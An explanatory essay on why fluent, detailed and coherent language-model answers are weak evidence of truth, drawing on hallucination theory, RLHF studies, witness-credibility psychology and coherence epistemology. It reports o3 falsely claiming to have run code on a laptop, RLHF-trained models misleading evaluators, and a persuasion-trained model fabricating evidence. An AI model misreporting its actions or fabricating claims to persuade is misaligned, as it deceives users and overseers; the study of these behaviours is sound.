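Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the accepted statements appear in the model's output and how often they appear in its training text.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to write errors. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will write it at least that often. If it rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability. When δ is small, the model doesn't offset this by giving too much probability to the statements it accepts, so the missing probability must be on other rejected statements, nearly all of which are errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

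The floor can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model is asked for a birthday absent from its training data and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. With δ at zero, the floor is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. To two decimal places, this is also how often a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates is wrong.

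Ordinary training keeps δ small. If a model assigned too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training adjusts the model to improve those predictions.

The formula is also compatible with fluent writing. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error too, but spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to classify such sentences almost perfectly. The bound therefore allows its spelling mistakes to fall to nearly zero. But birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and a wrong date has the same form as a right one.

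### Facts that appear once

How often the model is wrong depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once indicate how many others are missing, but they are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

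Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already connected facts that appear once to false output. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". For birthdays, with N training examples of which a share s appear once, it gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. The correction for sample size matters more than the round 20% suggests. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million.

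None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never be wrong. They think models keep guessing largely because of how people grade them. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a higher expected score than a blank. They would prefer instructions that state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and guessing would raise the expected score only for a model more than 90% sure of its answer.

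The grading affects what readers can see. An answer of "I don't know" would most clearly separate the unknown facts from the known ones, but a model that has learned to guess replaces it with a sentence that looks like all its others.

### Later theory

A larger training set would contain more birthdays, and one of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. That bound weakened as the training set grew and eventually guaranteed nothing. They could rule out this possibility only by adding an assumption. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) rules it out without one. It uses the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In this framework, a model that makes false statements must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, make false statements, regardless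 of the size of its training set. A model could avoid this by only repeating its training data, but few people would want to use such a model.

Their proof assumes that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. This comes close to assuming that fluency is no evidence of truth, since it means that no feature of an unseen statement gives any information about whether it is true. The assumption describes birthdays fairly well but arithmetic poorly, because a model can work out a sum it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays relies on a similar assumption, that each correct answer is a random draw. They also consider only plausible strings, though their main bound still holds if nonsense is included. The theory therefore explains how false statements can persist even when their form is perfect, but we still need measurements to know how often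 this happens.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied an algorithm that sees an endless list of correct strings from an unknown language, which we could think of as the set of true statements, and has to produce correct strings that it hasn't seen. They proved that if the candidate languages form a countable collection, some algorithm will make only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this result by showing that for certain uncountable collections, every algorithm goes on making errors at some minimum rate. Even in the countable case, the errors are only guaranteed to stop eventually, and someone reading the output can't tell whether they have stopped yet.

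### What happens to a feature when training rewards it

Preference training can also make a useful signal nearly useless. Suppose that, like the diagnostic feature in the earlier example, an assured tone appears in 90% of a model's true answers but only 30% of its false ones. Raters notice this, more or less consciously, and prefer answers with that tone. Developers then train the model on those preferences until the tone appears in 99% of true answers and 97% of false ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.02, so an assured tone can now raise a reader's confidence from 80% to only 80.3%, instead of 92%.

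The false answers changed more because they had more room to change. A rater may prefer an answer because it is right or because it looks right. When the model has the fact, its answer can be both, but when it doesn't, training can only make the answer look more convincing. Raters who could check every fact would prevent this by rejecting false answers however good they looked, but checking is slow and raters are busy.

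Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how raters respond to tone, using models that are now old. They added hidden instructions telling a model to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers. To estimate the true error rates, they also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

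Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of raters. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may simply sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive, mainly that Llama 2, which had undergone a lot of it, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Their data on grammar are more conclusive. Less than 1% of the 900 outputs in their first round had mistakes of grammar or spelling, so even in 2023 raters had almost no differences in fluency to judge by.

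*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured people's judgements before and after a model was trained on preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained two versions of the model, one with a reward based on general human preferences and the other with a reward based on people's judgements of this kind of argument.

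| Reading task | General reward | Task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. We can also treat an evaluator's approval as a feature of the answer. Its likelihood ratio is the share of correct answers approved divided by the share of wrong answers approved. With the general reward, evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. Even if they had approved every correct answer, the ratio would have been only 1/0.467, or 2.1, before training and 1/0.702, or 1.4, afterwards.

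In a separate programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after preference training. The trained model's programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, but they were less readable than before, so training did not make them more fluent. The experiment used small models and hurried judges, and it is too limited to settle how much preference training misleads people who use current systems.

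### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to assert things confidently. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which it describes as a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by around 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1% and unverified claims by 4.2%. Because weasel words make a claim vaguer, these results suggest that training doesn't only make models sound more confident. People seem to reward wording that satisfies them, which can be vague or bold depending on the question.

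In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for persuading a larger one. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade the larger model, the juror, to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that had no basis in it.

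When a juror started with a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over those steps, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had rewarded fabrication. The strategies associated with the largest shifts in belief included misrepresentation and false information, but also honest ones such as appeals to logic, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

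When the researchers showed the same version of the prosecutor invented claims from different stages of training, it recognised the later ones as false more easily. Even so, the juror's beliefs shifted further as training went on. The juror was a model, and the same model also counted the fabrications, so the results don't show how many people would have believed them. They do show how quickly the link between persuasiveness and truth can weaken when only persuasion is rewarded. Wei and colleagues got a better balance by telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and penalising the others, but this requires someone who can tell which strategies are acceptable.

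### Better writers are often better informed

Over the history of the field, it is broadly true that the models that write best have also tended to be the most accurate. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, and regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind". A trigram model makes the same prediction when the sentence begins with "He", because it uses only the words "out of", so over the two sentences together it must be wrong at least half the time. An error like "She was out of his mind" was a good reason to doubt the rest of a text.

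But this is a comparison between models, and it can hold even if fluency does not separate true answers from false ones within any single model. In the made-up figures below, each model gives 1,000 answers, and within each model fluent and clumsy answers are equally likely to be true.

| | Fluent answers | True among fluent | Clumsy answers | True among clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 600 | 40% | 400 | 40% |
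| New model | 990 | 80% | 10 | 80% |
| Both together | 1,590 | 65% | 410 | 41% |

If a reader picks an answer from the combined pile without knowing which model wrote it, fluency is some evidence that the answer is true, since 65% of the fluent answers are true and only 41% of the clumsy ones. This is because a fluent answer is more likely to come from the new model, which is right more often. Once the reader knows which model wrote the answer, its fluency adds no further evidence, and people who use an assistant nearly always know which one they are using.

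Fluency no longer helps much even in comparing one model with another. The three models in the earlier table of AA-Omniscience results differed widely in how often their definite answers were false, but readers probably couldn't rank them correctly by their grammar.

The objection is stronger when it compares answers from a single model. A model writing in a language that was rare in its training data may well make both grammatical and factual errors, because it had little text in that language to learn from. Clumsy wording would then be a sign of possible factual errors, though a rare one in the languages that models write well. Hosking and colleagues' own checks also found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, a difference the crowdworkers failed to notice. But the comparison was partly between answers written under different hidden instructions, including one to respond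 "as if you are an expert", so the result may not hold among answers to the same request.

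## Why detail does not show that a claim is drawn from fact

The account did not need to say that Hugh Pellering retired with failing eyesight, or that his gate opened at exactly 40 centimetres. But these details make it more believable, because they seem like things a writer could only have found in a record. We would have some reason to react that way if a person had told us the story, because people find such details hard to invent, whereas a language model can produce them easily.

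### What detail costs a liar

In 1967 the psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that accounts of real experience are richer in detail than invented ones. *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual explanation that lying is harder than telling the truth. An honest witness only has to recall what happened, while a liar has to make up a story, remember it, perhaps repeat it months later, and improvise answers to unexpected questions and remember those too. Liars also put more effort into seeming honest, which leaves them less attention for the story.

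Detail is also risky for a liar. "I was out" is hard to refute, but the police can check several parts of "I was in the Crown at nine, and the barman had his arm in a sling." If each checkable detail carried a 5% chance of exposure, a lie with ten of them would be exposed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An honest witness runs much less risk, so a listener has some reason to believe a person who offers checkable details, even before anyone checks them.

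### How well detail works with people

Psychologists mainly use two methods to score accounts for such qualities. Criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), which builds on Undeutsch's idea, rates a transcript on 19 criteria, including the quantity of details and how well the story fits into its setting. Courts in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands admit CBCA assessments as evidence. Reality monitoring (RM) comes from separate research on how people distinguish their memories from things they imagined, and is used to check accounts for sights, sounds, places and times.

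Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of the two methods and found that true accounts scored an average of 1.03 standard deviations higher than invented ones (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.27). That is a large effect for psychology, but it covers whole sets of criteria, many of which have little to do with detail. In *Reality Monitoring* (2021), Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues pooled 40 studies and reported results for each RM criterion separately. The first row of the table gives the result for both methods, and the other rows come from the RM analysis. The last two columns are converted from the effect sizes, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. The likelihood ratio is for an account that scores above the midpoint between the two averages.

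| What the raters scored | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance that a true account outscores an invented one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, CBCA and RM | 1.03 | 77% | 2.3 |
| All RM criteria | 0.54 | 65% | 1.5 |
| Details of time | 0.51 | 64% | 1.5 |
| Sensory details | 0.36 | 60% | 1.3 |
| Details of place | 0.25 | 57% | 1.2 |

A human account that is rich in sensory details deserves only a little more belief than one that isn't. Hearing those details would move a listener from 50% confidence to about 57%.

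Simpler instructions can do better than these single criteria. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people judged true and false alibis however they liked, or rated only how detailed each one was. Those who judged freely rated honest and dishonest statements almost the same. The detail ratings separated them with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement looks more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) In another of the researchers' studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and believed anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail. They correctly judged 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, so a score of six or more had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favor of honesty.

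All these figures warrant caution. The results of the 56 studies varied far more than chance would explain. Gancedo and colleagues' figure for RM as a whole is less than half the 1.26 found in the 2016 analysis. This may be partly because they left out unpublished studies, which had shown larger effects in the earlier analysis. Of the three kinds of detail in the table, they expect only the result for details of time to hold generally. The results for the other two may even be reversed in some settings. For children's testimony, Amado, Arce and Fariña found a difference of 0.79 in total CBCA scores and expected it to generalise. But in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults*, Amado, Arce and colleagues (2016) found that the results for adults did not generalise.

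Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021) re-examined the question in *Validity of content‐based techniques for credibility assessment*, using 71 studies, because simulations had shown that pooling a biased set of studies can produce an effect where none exists. After correcting for bias, they still found a moderate to large effect, but the studies differed too much to give a precise figure.

In studies of real court cases, researchers often rely on confessions to determine which statements were true. But a guilty person is more likely to confess when the accusation is detailed and convincing, so true accusations with little detail are less likely to be counted as true. This makes detail look like a better sign of truth than it is.

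Familiarity is a more important limit for language models. In some studies, CBCA scores depended more on how familiar the speaker was with the kind of event than on whether the account was true. Someone who has spent much time in hospitals can easily invent a hospital visit, because they already know the corridors, the forms and the waiting.

### Why neither cost applies to a language model

A language model is much like a well-informed liar on almost every subject, because it has learned from an enormous number of biographies, court reports and technical manuals. It also avoids the small effort a liar must make to invent details and remember them. Generating an invented date takes no more computation than generating a true one, and the model doesn't have to memorise its story because it receives the text so far at every step.

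A witness who knows that a barrister may ask about a detail leaves it out if it isn't true. The risk of exposure doesn't stop a language model from including false details in the same way. The nearest equivalent is a penalty during training, which works only if the raters check the details. Raters who don't check may reward a false detail because it makes the answer look well researched.

Developers could discourage false details by consistently penalising them in training, much as Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers. A model trained this way might give the year when it had one and otherwise write "in the early twentieth century". Its details would then be evidence of truth, to the extent that the training had worked. Models differ in how often they decline to answer, which suggests that training can have some effect of this kind. But a reader can't tell from one detailed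 answer how well the training worked.

Without such training, the kind of text largely determines whether a detail appears. A model that has learned the conventions of biography will probably write a year after "Hugh Pellering (" whether or not its training data contained a year for him. What it has learned about him affects which year it writes much more than whether it writes one.

Effort and fear of exposure may not be the whole explanation, even for people. The human case closest to confabulation is a false memory planted by someone else's suggestion, where the speaker isn't lying. Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009) applied CBCA to accounts of this kind in *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, and the 2016 meta-analysis cites their work among the studies that generally support the idea that real experience produces richer accounts. The theory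 behind reality monitoring predicts this, because someone who saw a dam burst would have stored the noise and the cold along with the event, while someone who only imagined it would have stored less of that detail.

But this doesn't help with a language model, which was not at the dam. The cold water in its sentence comes from text that people wrote, whether the sentence is true or false.

### A computer that o3 did not have

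In 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it tended to make up actions it claimed to have taken to reach its answers, such as running code. In one conversation, o3, which had no access to a laptop, claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

A model trained on programmers' online posts can easily produce a sentence giving the make and year of the computer it supposedly used to get a result, because programmers often mention their machine when they discuss results. From a person, the same sentence would be fairly persuasive. It explains how they came to know the result, and the make and year of a computer are odd things to invent, since a liar who wanted to seem careful would more likely just say "I checked".

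The case shows that a model can invent this sort of circumstantial detail, but not how often it does. We would also need to know how often o3 gave similar detail when it really had run the code. If it did so about equally often in both situations, the mention of a laptop is no evidence that it ran the code. Where the program records the tools a model has used, that record, unlike the model's description, would show whether the code was run.

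### Are false answers more detailed than true ones?

The experiments on human testimony found that people gave richer accounts when they were telling the truth. In contrast, Sui and colleagues, whose narrativity scores were mentioned earlier, found that the false text was more like a story. The table adds their third dataset, BEGIN. The last column shows the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

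| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Hallucinated | Truthful | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the false ones, set against reference answers | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |

I don't think the data support distrusting an answer because it sounds like a story. The gaps in FaithDial and BEGIN would support this if we took them at face value, since they are about as large as the effect for RM as a whole in human testimony, but in the other direction. The problem with taking them at face value goes beyond who wrote the responses.

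For FaithDial and BEGIN, Sui and colleagues counted any response not labeled "hallucination" as truthful. In FaithDial, that includes responses annotators marked as generic or uncooperative. A reply like "That's interesting, I didn't know that" contains no false claim, but it also contains almost no claim and little narrative. Such replies probably lower the truthful group's average, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect how much a response says rather than whether it is true.

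BEGIN mixes responses from several models and human writers. If one of them wrote more narrative responses and also made more mistakes, the combined data would show a gap even if narrativity predicted nothing within any one writer's responses. HaluEval's false answers were written to be plausible for a test, and may not resemble the mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly. Narrativity is also a rough measure of detail, since a list of twelve dates is very detailed but would probably score low.

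*Confabulation* also describes hallucinated text as more coherent, but the regression behind that description compares coherence with narrativity, not with whether the response was false. Across 65,287 responses, the more story-like ones had higher coherence scores, a statistically significant result. But the pseudo R², a measure of fit, was only 0.004, where 0 means that one score does not help predict the other. With that many responses, even a tiny association will be statistically significant.

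A direct test would count the names, dates and figures in one model's spontaneous mistakes and in its correct answers to the same kind of question. These three datasets can't be used for that comparison, so the case against detail as a sign of truth rests mainly on how models produce detail.

### More details, more chances to be wrong

There is also a point about detail that needs no experiment. An account is entirely true only if every statement in it is true, so adding a statement can never make the whole account more probable. For n statements,

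P(all n true) = P(1st) × P(2nd | 1st) × … × P(nth | all the earlier ones)

and no factor on the right can be greater than 1.

The four sentences about Pellering make about twenty separate claims. Suppose a model writes a similar paragraph about a real engineer, and each claim has a 97% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. That is better than most people would expect from a model on an obscure subject. The chance that the whole paragraph is right is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If the claims supported each other so well that each had a 99% chance, the figure would be 82%, still lower than the chance that any one of them is right.

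A detailed answer isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong about the thing the reader asked. Say the reader only wants to know who designed the gate, and starts out 80% confident in the name. The other nineteen facts could all be wrong without changing who designed it. How they affect the reader's confidence in the name depends on the likelihood ratio, which differs between a witness and a model.

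Suppose we use the ratio of 2.3 from the first row of the earlier table for a human witness. The details would then raise confidence in the name from 80% to 90%, but the chance that the witness got everything right, at 97% per fact, would be only about 51%. With a language model and a ratio of 1, confidence in the name stays at 80%, and the chance that everything is right is about 45%. So detail from a witness can be good evidence for the main claim even though it makes some error more likely, while detail from the model makes an error more likely without adding evidence for the claim.

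In 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, the company's own test of knowledge about people. This was about twice the rate of the earlier model o1. OpenAI attributed the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. Someone reading such a model's answers may learn more from each one and also pick up more errors.

Vague answers aren't better in general. "He was an engineer who made reservoirs safer" is more likely to be true than the full biography, mostly because it says so little. Someone who needs the date has to ask for it and then find some other reason to trust it.

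### Longer explanations convince people anyway

Readers don't seem to trust a longer answer less, even though it could be wrong in more ways. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people how three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) answered multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. After a model gave an answer, the researchers asked it to explain that answer. Participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

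Most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they could also give their own answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

In the main test of length, 179 people saw explanations in one of three sizes. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement like "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanation was long.

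None of that extra confidence was justified, because the researchers had fixed the answers before varying the length. An answer that came with 115 words was as likely to be right as the same answer with nine, so length had a likelihood ratio of 1 by design. The additional reasons also didn't help people spot the wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data fitted "no difference" about four times better than a difference. Both figures are probably lower because the researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded, regardless of whether the answers were right.

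The experiment is better evidence about readers than about models. Length is only a rough measure of detail, and a model that chose its own length might write more when it was right, or when it was wrong. In a companion experiment, 122 people read explanations the models wrote without instructions about length or confidence. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, so the ordinary explanations weren't much help either.

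The models' own probabilities did much better on the same questions, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.78. For the multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D. The probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to simulate a system that said "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. In the simulation, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, a hundred words of reasons had mostly made people more confident.

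## Why agreement among the parts of one answer adds no support

People tend to believe a story whose parts fit together. They are often right to do so when the parts come from independent witnesses, because agreement between the accounts can be better evidence than any one account. But a language model generates each sentence of an answer to follow from the ones before it, so the agreement among the events in Hugh Pellering's invented life adds no support.

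### Lewis's witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic version of the argument in 1946. In his example, several witnesses, none very trustworthy, independently tell the same story. Each report alone may confirm the story only slightly, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Their agreement can still make it highly probable, because witnesses who aren't telling the truth could tell a great many different stories and would be unlikely to pick the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis compared this to drawing marbles from a large lot and getting the only white one every time.

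The argument that agreement among reports supports their truth depends on two conditions. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) examines both in detail. First, each report must, on its own, raise the probability of its content at least slightly. Second, the reports must be independent of one another. Lewis wrote that a coherent story is no evidence of fact if someone "fabricated [it] out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel". Likewise, when unreliable witnesses meet beforehand to make their stories match, their agreement gives the police no additional evidence.

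Independence needs a careful definition, because the reports of honest witnesses do tend to go together. In Olsson's example, Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal, and Helen says that Robert has a gun. Peter's report makes Helen's more probable even if the two have never met, because it makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, and criminals often have guns. This is harmless, since the connection runs through the facts. For two witnesses who report the same thing, A, independence means that

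P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two reports. In words, once we know whether A is true, hearing one report tells us nothing more about whether we will hear the other.

### Ten suspects

Suppose the police have ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is guilty. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness therefore names any particular innocent suspect with probability 0.7/9, or about 0.078.

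If one witness names Smith, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.078, or about 3.9, and the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If the witnesses are independent, we can multiply their ratios. The table also covers witnesses who repeat the first one and witnesses who are right only as often as someone guessing.

| Witnesses naming Smith | Independent | Later ones repeat the first | Independent, but only guessing |
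|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Three | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

We can check the 0.62 by counting. Two independent witnesses both name the culprit 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and both name the same innocent person about 5.4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 62% of the time.

A witness who repeats the first report would have named Smith whether or not Smith did it, so the extra report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Olsson points out that even a slight influence of one witness on another reduces the effect of agreement, though it doesn't cancel it. In this example, if the second witness copies the first one time in ten, two agreeing reports bring the probability to 0.48 instead of 0.62. If the second witness copies half the time, the probability is 0.34, hardly better than with a single report.

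Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more suspects. With a thousand suspects and the same witnesses, one report would still give a probability of 0.30, but two agreeing reports would give more than 0.99, because mistaken witnesses would have many more ways to disagree. This is Lewis's point about the marbles. It also explains why a long, specific story is so persuasive when two strangers tell it, and why we should be less impressed when only one person does.

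### Can worthless reports become evidence together?

The philosopher Laurence BonJour accepted Lewis's condition of independence but argued in 1985 that the witnesses need no credibility of their own. If that were right, enough agreement could turn worthless reports into evidence. Olsson proved that agreement can't do this, given independence as he defines it. A report that is right only by chance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s gives 1, as the last column of the table shows.

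There is a loophole, which Huemer (2011) describes in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* The proof needs full independence, but agreement can count as evidence under a weaker condition, namely that

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A)

Once one witness has asserted A, the other is more likely to agree if A is true than if A is false.

The loophole works in the following case. Two witnesses both name the real culprit one time in ten. The rest of the time, they protect the culprit by naming two different innocent people. Either witness alone is no better than a guesser who is right 10% of the time. But if they name the same person, that person must be guilty, because they never agree on anyone else.

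Huemer noticed that the condition has an odd consequence. In this example, if neither witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty goes up slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. He avoids this by redefining a worthless report as one that makes no difference when the other witness doesn't back it up. The example also shows how demanding the loophole is, since these witnesses had an arrangement that made their false stories disagree. Witnesses who collude normally have an arrangement that makes their false stories agree, and a language model in effect has one too.

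### What made the reports agree

*Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation* (Wheeler and Scheines, 2013) describes a murder case in which two witnesses give the police the same detailed account of how Mrs White killed her employer, Dr Black. The police believe the witnesses have never spoken to each other, so the agreement strengthens the case against her. Then they find out that one witness was nowhere near the scene and only repeated what the other had told her to say. The statements are as coherent as before, but their coherence no longer supports the account.

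Wheeler and Scheines express this with a measure of coherence that the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

S(E₁, E₂) = P(E₁ and E₂) / [P(E₁) × P(E₂)]

A value of 1 means no association, and higher values mean more coherence. Focused correlation compares this measure, calculated on the assumption that a hypothesis H is true, with the same measure without that assumption:

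focused correlation = S(E₁, E₂ | H) / S(E₁, E₂)

For the ten suspects, H is that Smith is guilty, and E₁ and E₂ are the two reports that name him.

| | Independent witnesses | Second repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's measure | 1.44 | 10 |
| Shogenji's measure if Smith is guilty | 1 | 3.33 |
| Focused correlation | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Probability that Smith is guilty | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The copied reports are about seven times as coherent as the independent ones on Shogenji's measure, but they support Smith's guilt less. Focused correlation ranks the two pairs correctly. Wheeler and Scheines prove that it always does so when two pairs share a report and all the reports are equally strong on their own. Only the comparison between the two values is informative here, because focused correlation is below 1 for both pairs. It is always below 1 for independent witnesses, even though their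 reports do support the hypothesis.

A larger version of the murder case shows that the causes of the coherence can matter more than its amount. The police learn that Black had recently inherited a fortune, which gives White a possible motive. They could then learn any of three other things. The first is a newspaper report that Black was rich. It fits the inheritance very well, but the inheritance explains it, so once the police know about the money, the report adds no evidence about who killed him. The second is Miss Scarlett's testimony that White did it. Even weak testimony adds some support, as long as she is more likely to accuse White if White is guilty. The third is that White was bankrupt. Her bankruptcy has nothing to do with Black's inheritance, so the two facts don't cohere at all, yet together they can support her guilt more strongly than the inheritance and Scarlett's testimony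 do.

### What the impossibility results prove

Even among independent witnesses, more coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth. Bovens and Hartmann published a proof of this in 2003, and Olsson published a different one in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*. Both proofs assume conditions that should help coherence. The witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and their reliability is the same in the two cases being compared. Under these conditions, no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report will always give the higher score to the story that is more likely to be true. (Olsson's version leaves out trivial measures, which give the same score to every case of agreement.)

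A small example illustrates the idea behind Olsson's proof. Each witness either knows who the culprit is or picks at random among all the suspects. Two witnesses name the same person, and the table gives the probability that they are right.

| | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Each witness knows the culprit 10% of the time | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Each witness knows the culprit 50% of the time | 0.93 | 0.90 |

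Agreement among witnesses is more striking when they pick the same suspect out of ten than out of two. Shogenji's measure of coherence scores their reports 10 in the ten-suspect case and 2 in the two-suspect case. But if the witnesses rarely know the culprit, the ten-suspect reports are less likely to be true, despite being more coherent. A measure that scored the two-suspect case higher would be wrong when the witnesses know the culprit half the time. Olsson shows that any measure that distinguishes between such cases ranks them wrongly at some level of witness reliability.

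The two cases above had different starting probabilities, 0.10 and 0.50, but Bovens and Hartmann's proof does not depend on such a difference. They compare two sets of three statements that have the same starting probability of being true as a whole, and find that the level of reliability still determines which set is more probable after the reports.

The two proofs rule out only a rule without exceptions, so coherence among independent sources can still be a decent rule of thumb. Agreement raised the probability above its starting value in all four cells of the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Olsson also wrote, computer simulations have found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases.

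*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) questions the assumptions behind both results and discusses several ways a defender of coherence could resist them. One is to require the two cases to have more in common. Huemer argues that each statement in one case should have the same starting probability as its counterpart in the other, which would rule out the comparison in the table. In an earlier review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) pointed out that Shogenji's measure then survives. But this result is fairly trivial, because fixing those probabilities fixes the bottom of Shogenji's fraction, and the top is just the starting probability that all the statements are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the more things we hold equal, the closer we get to making coherence a sign of truth by definition.

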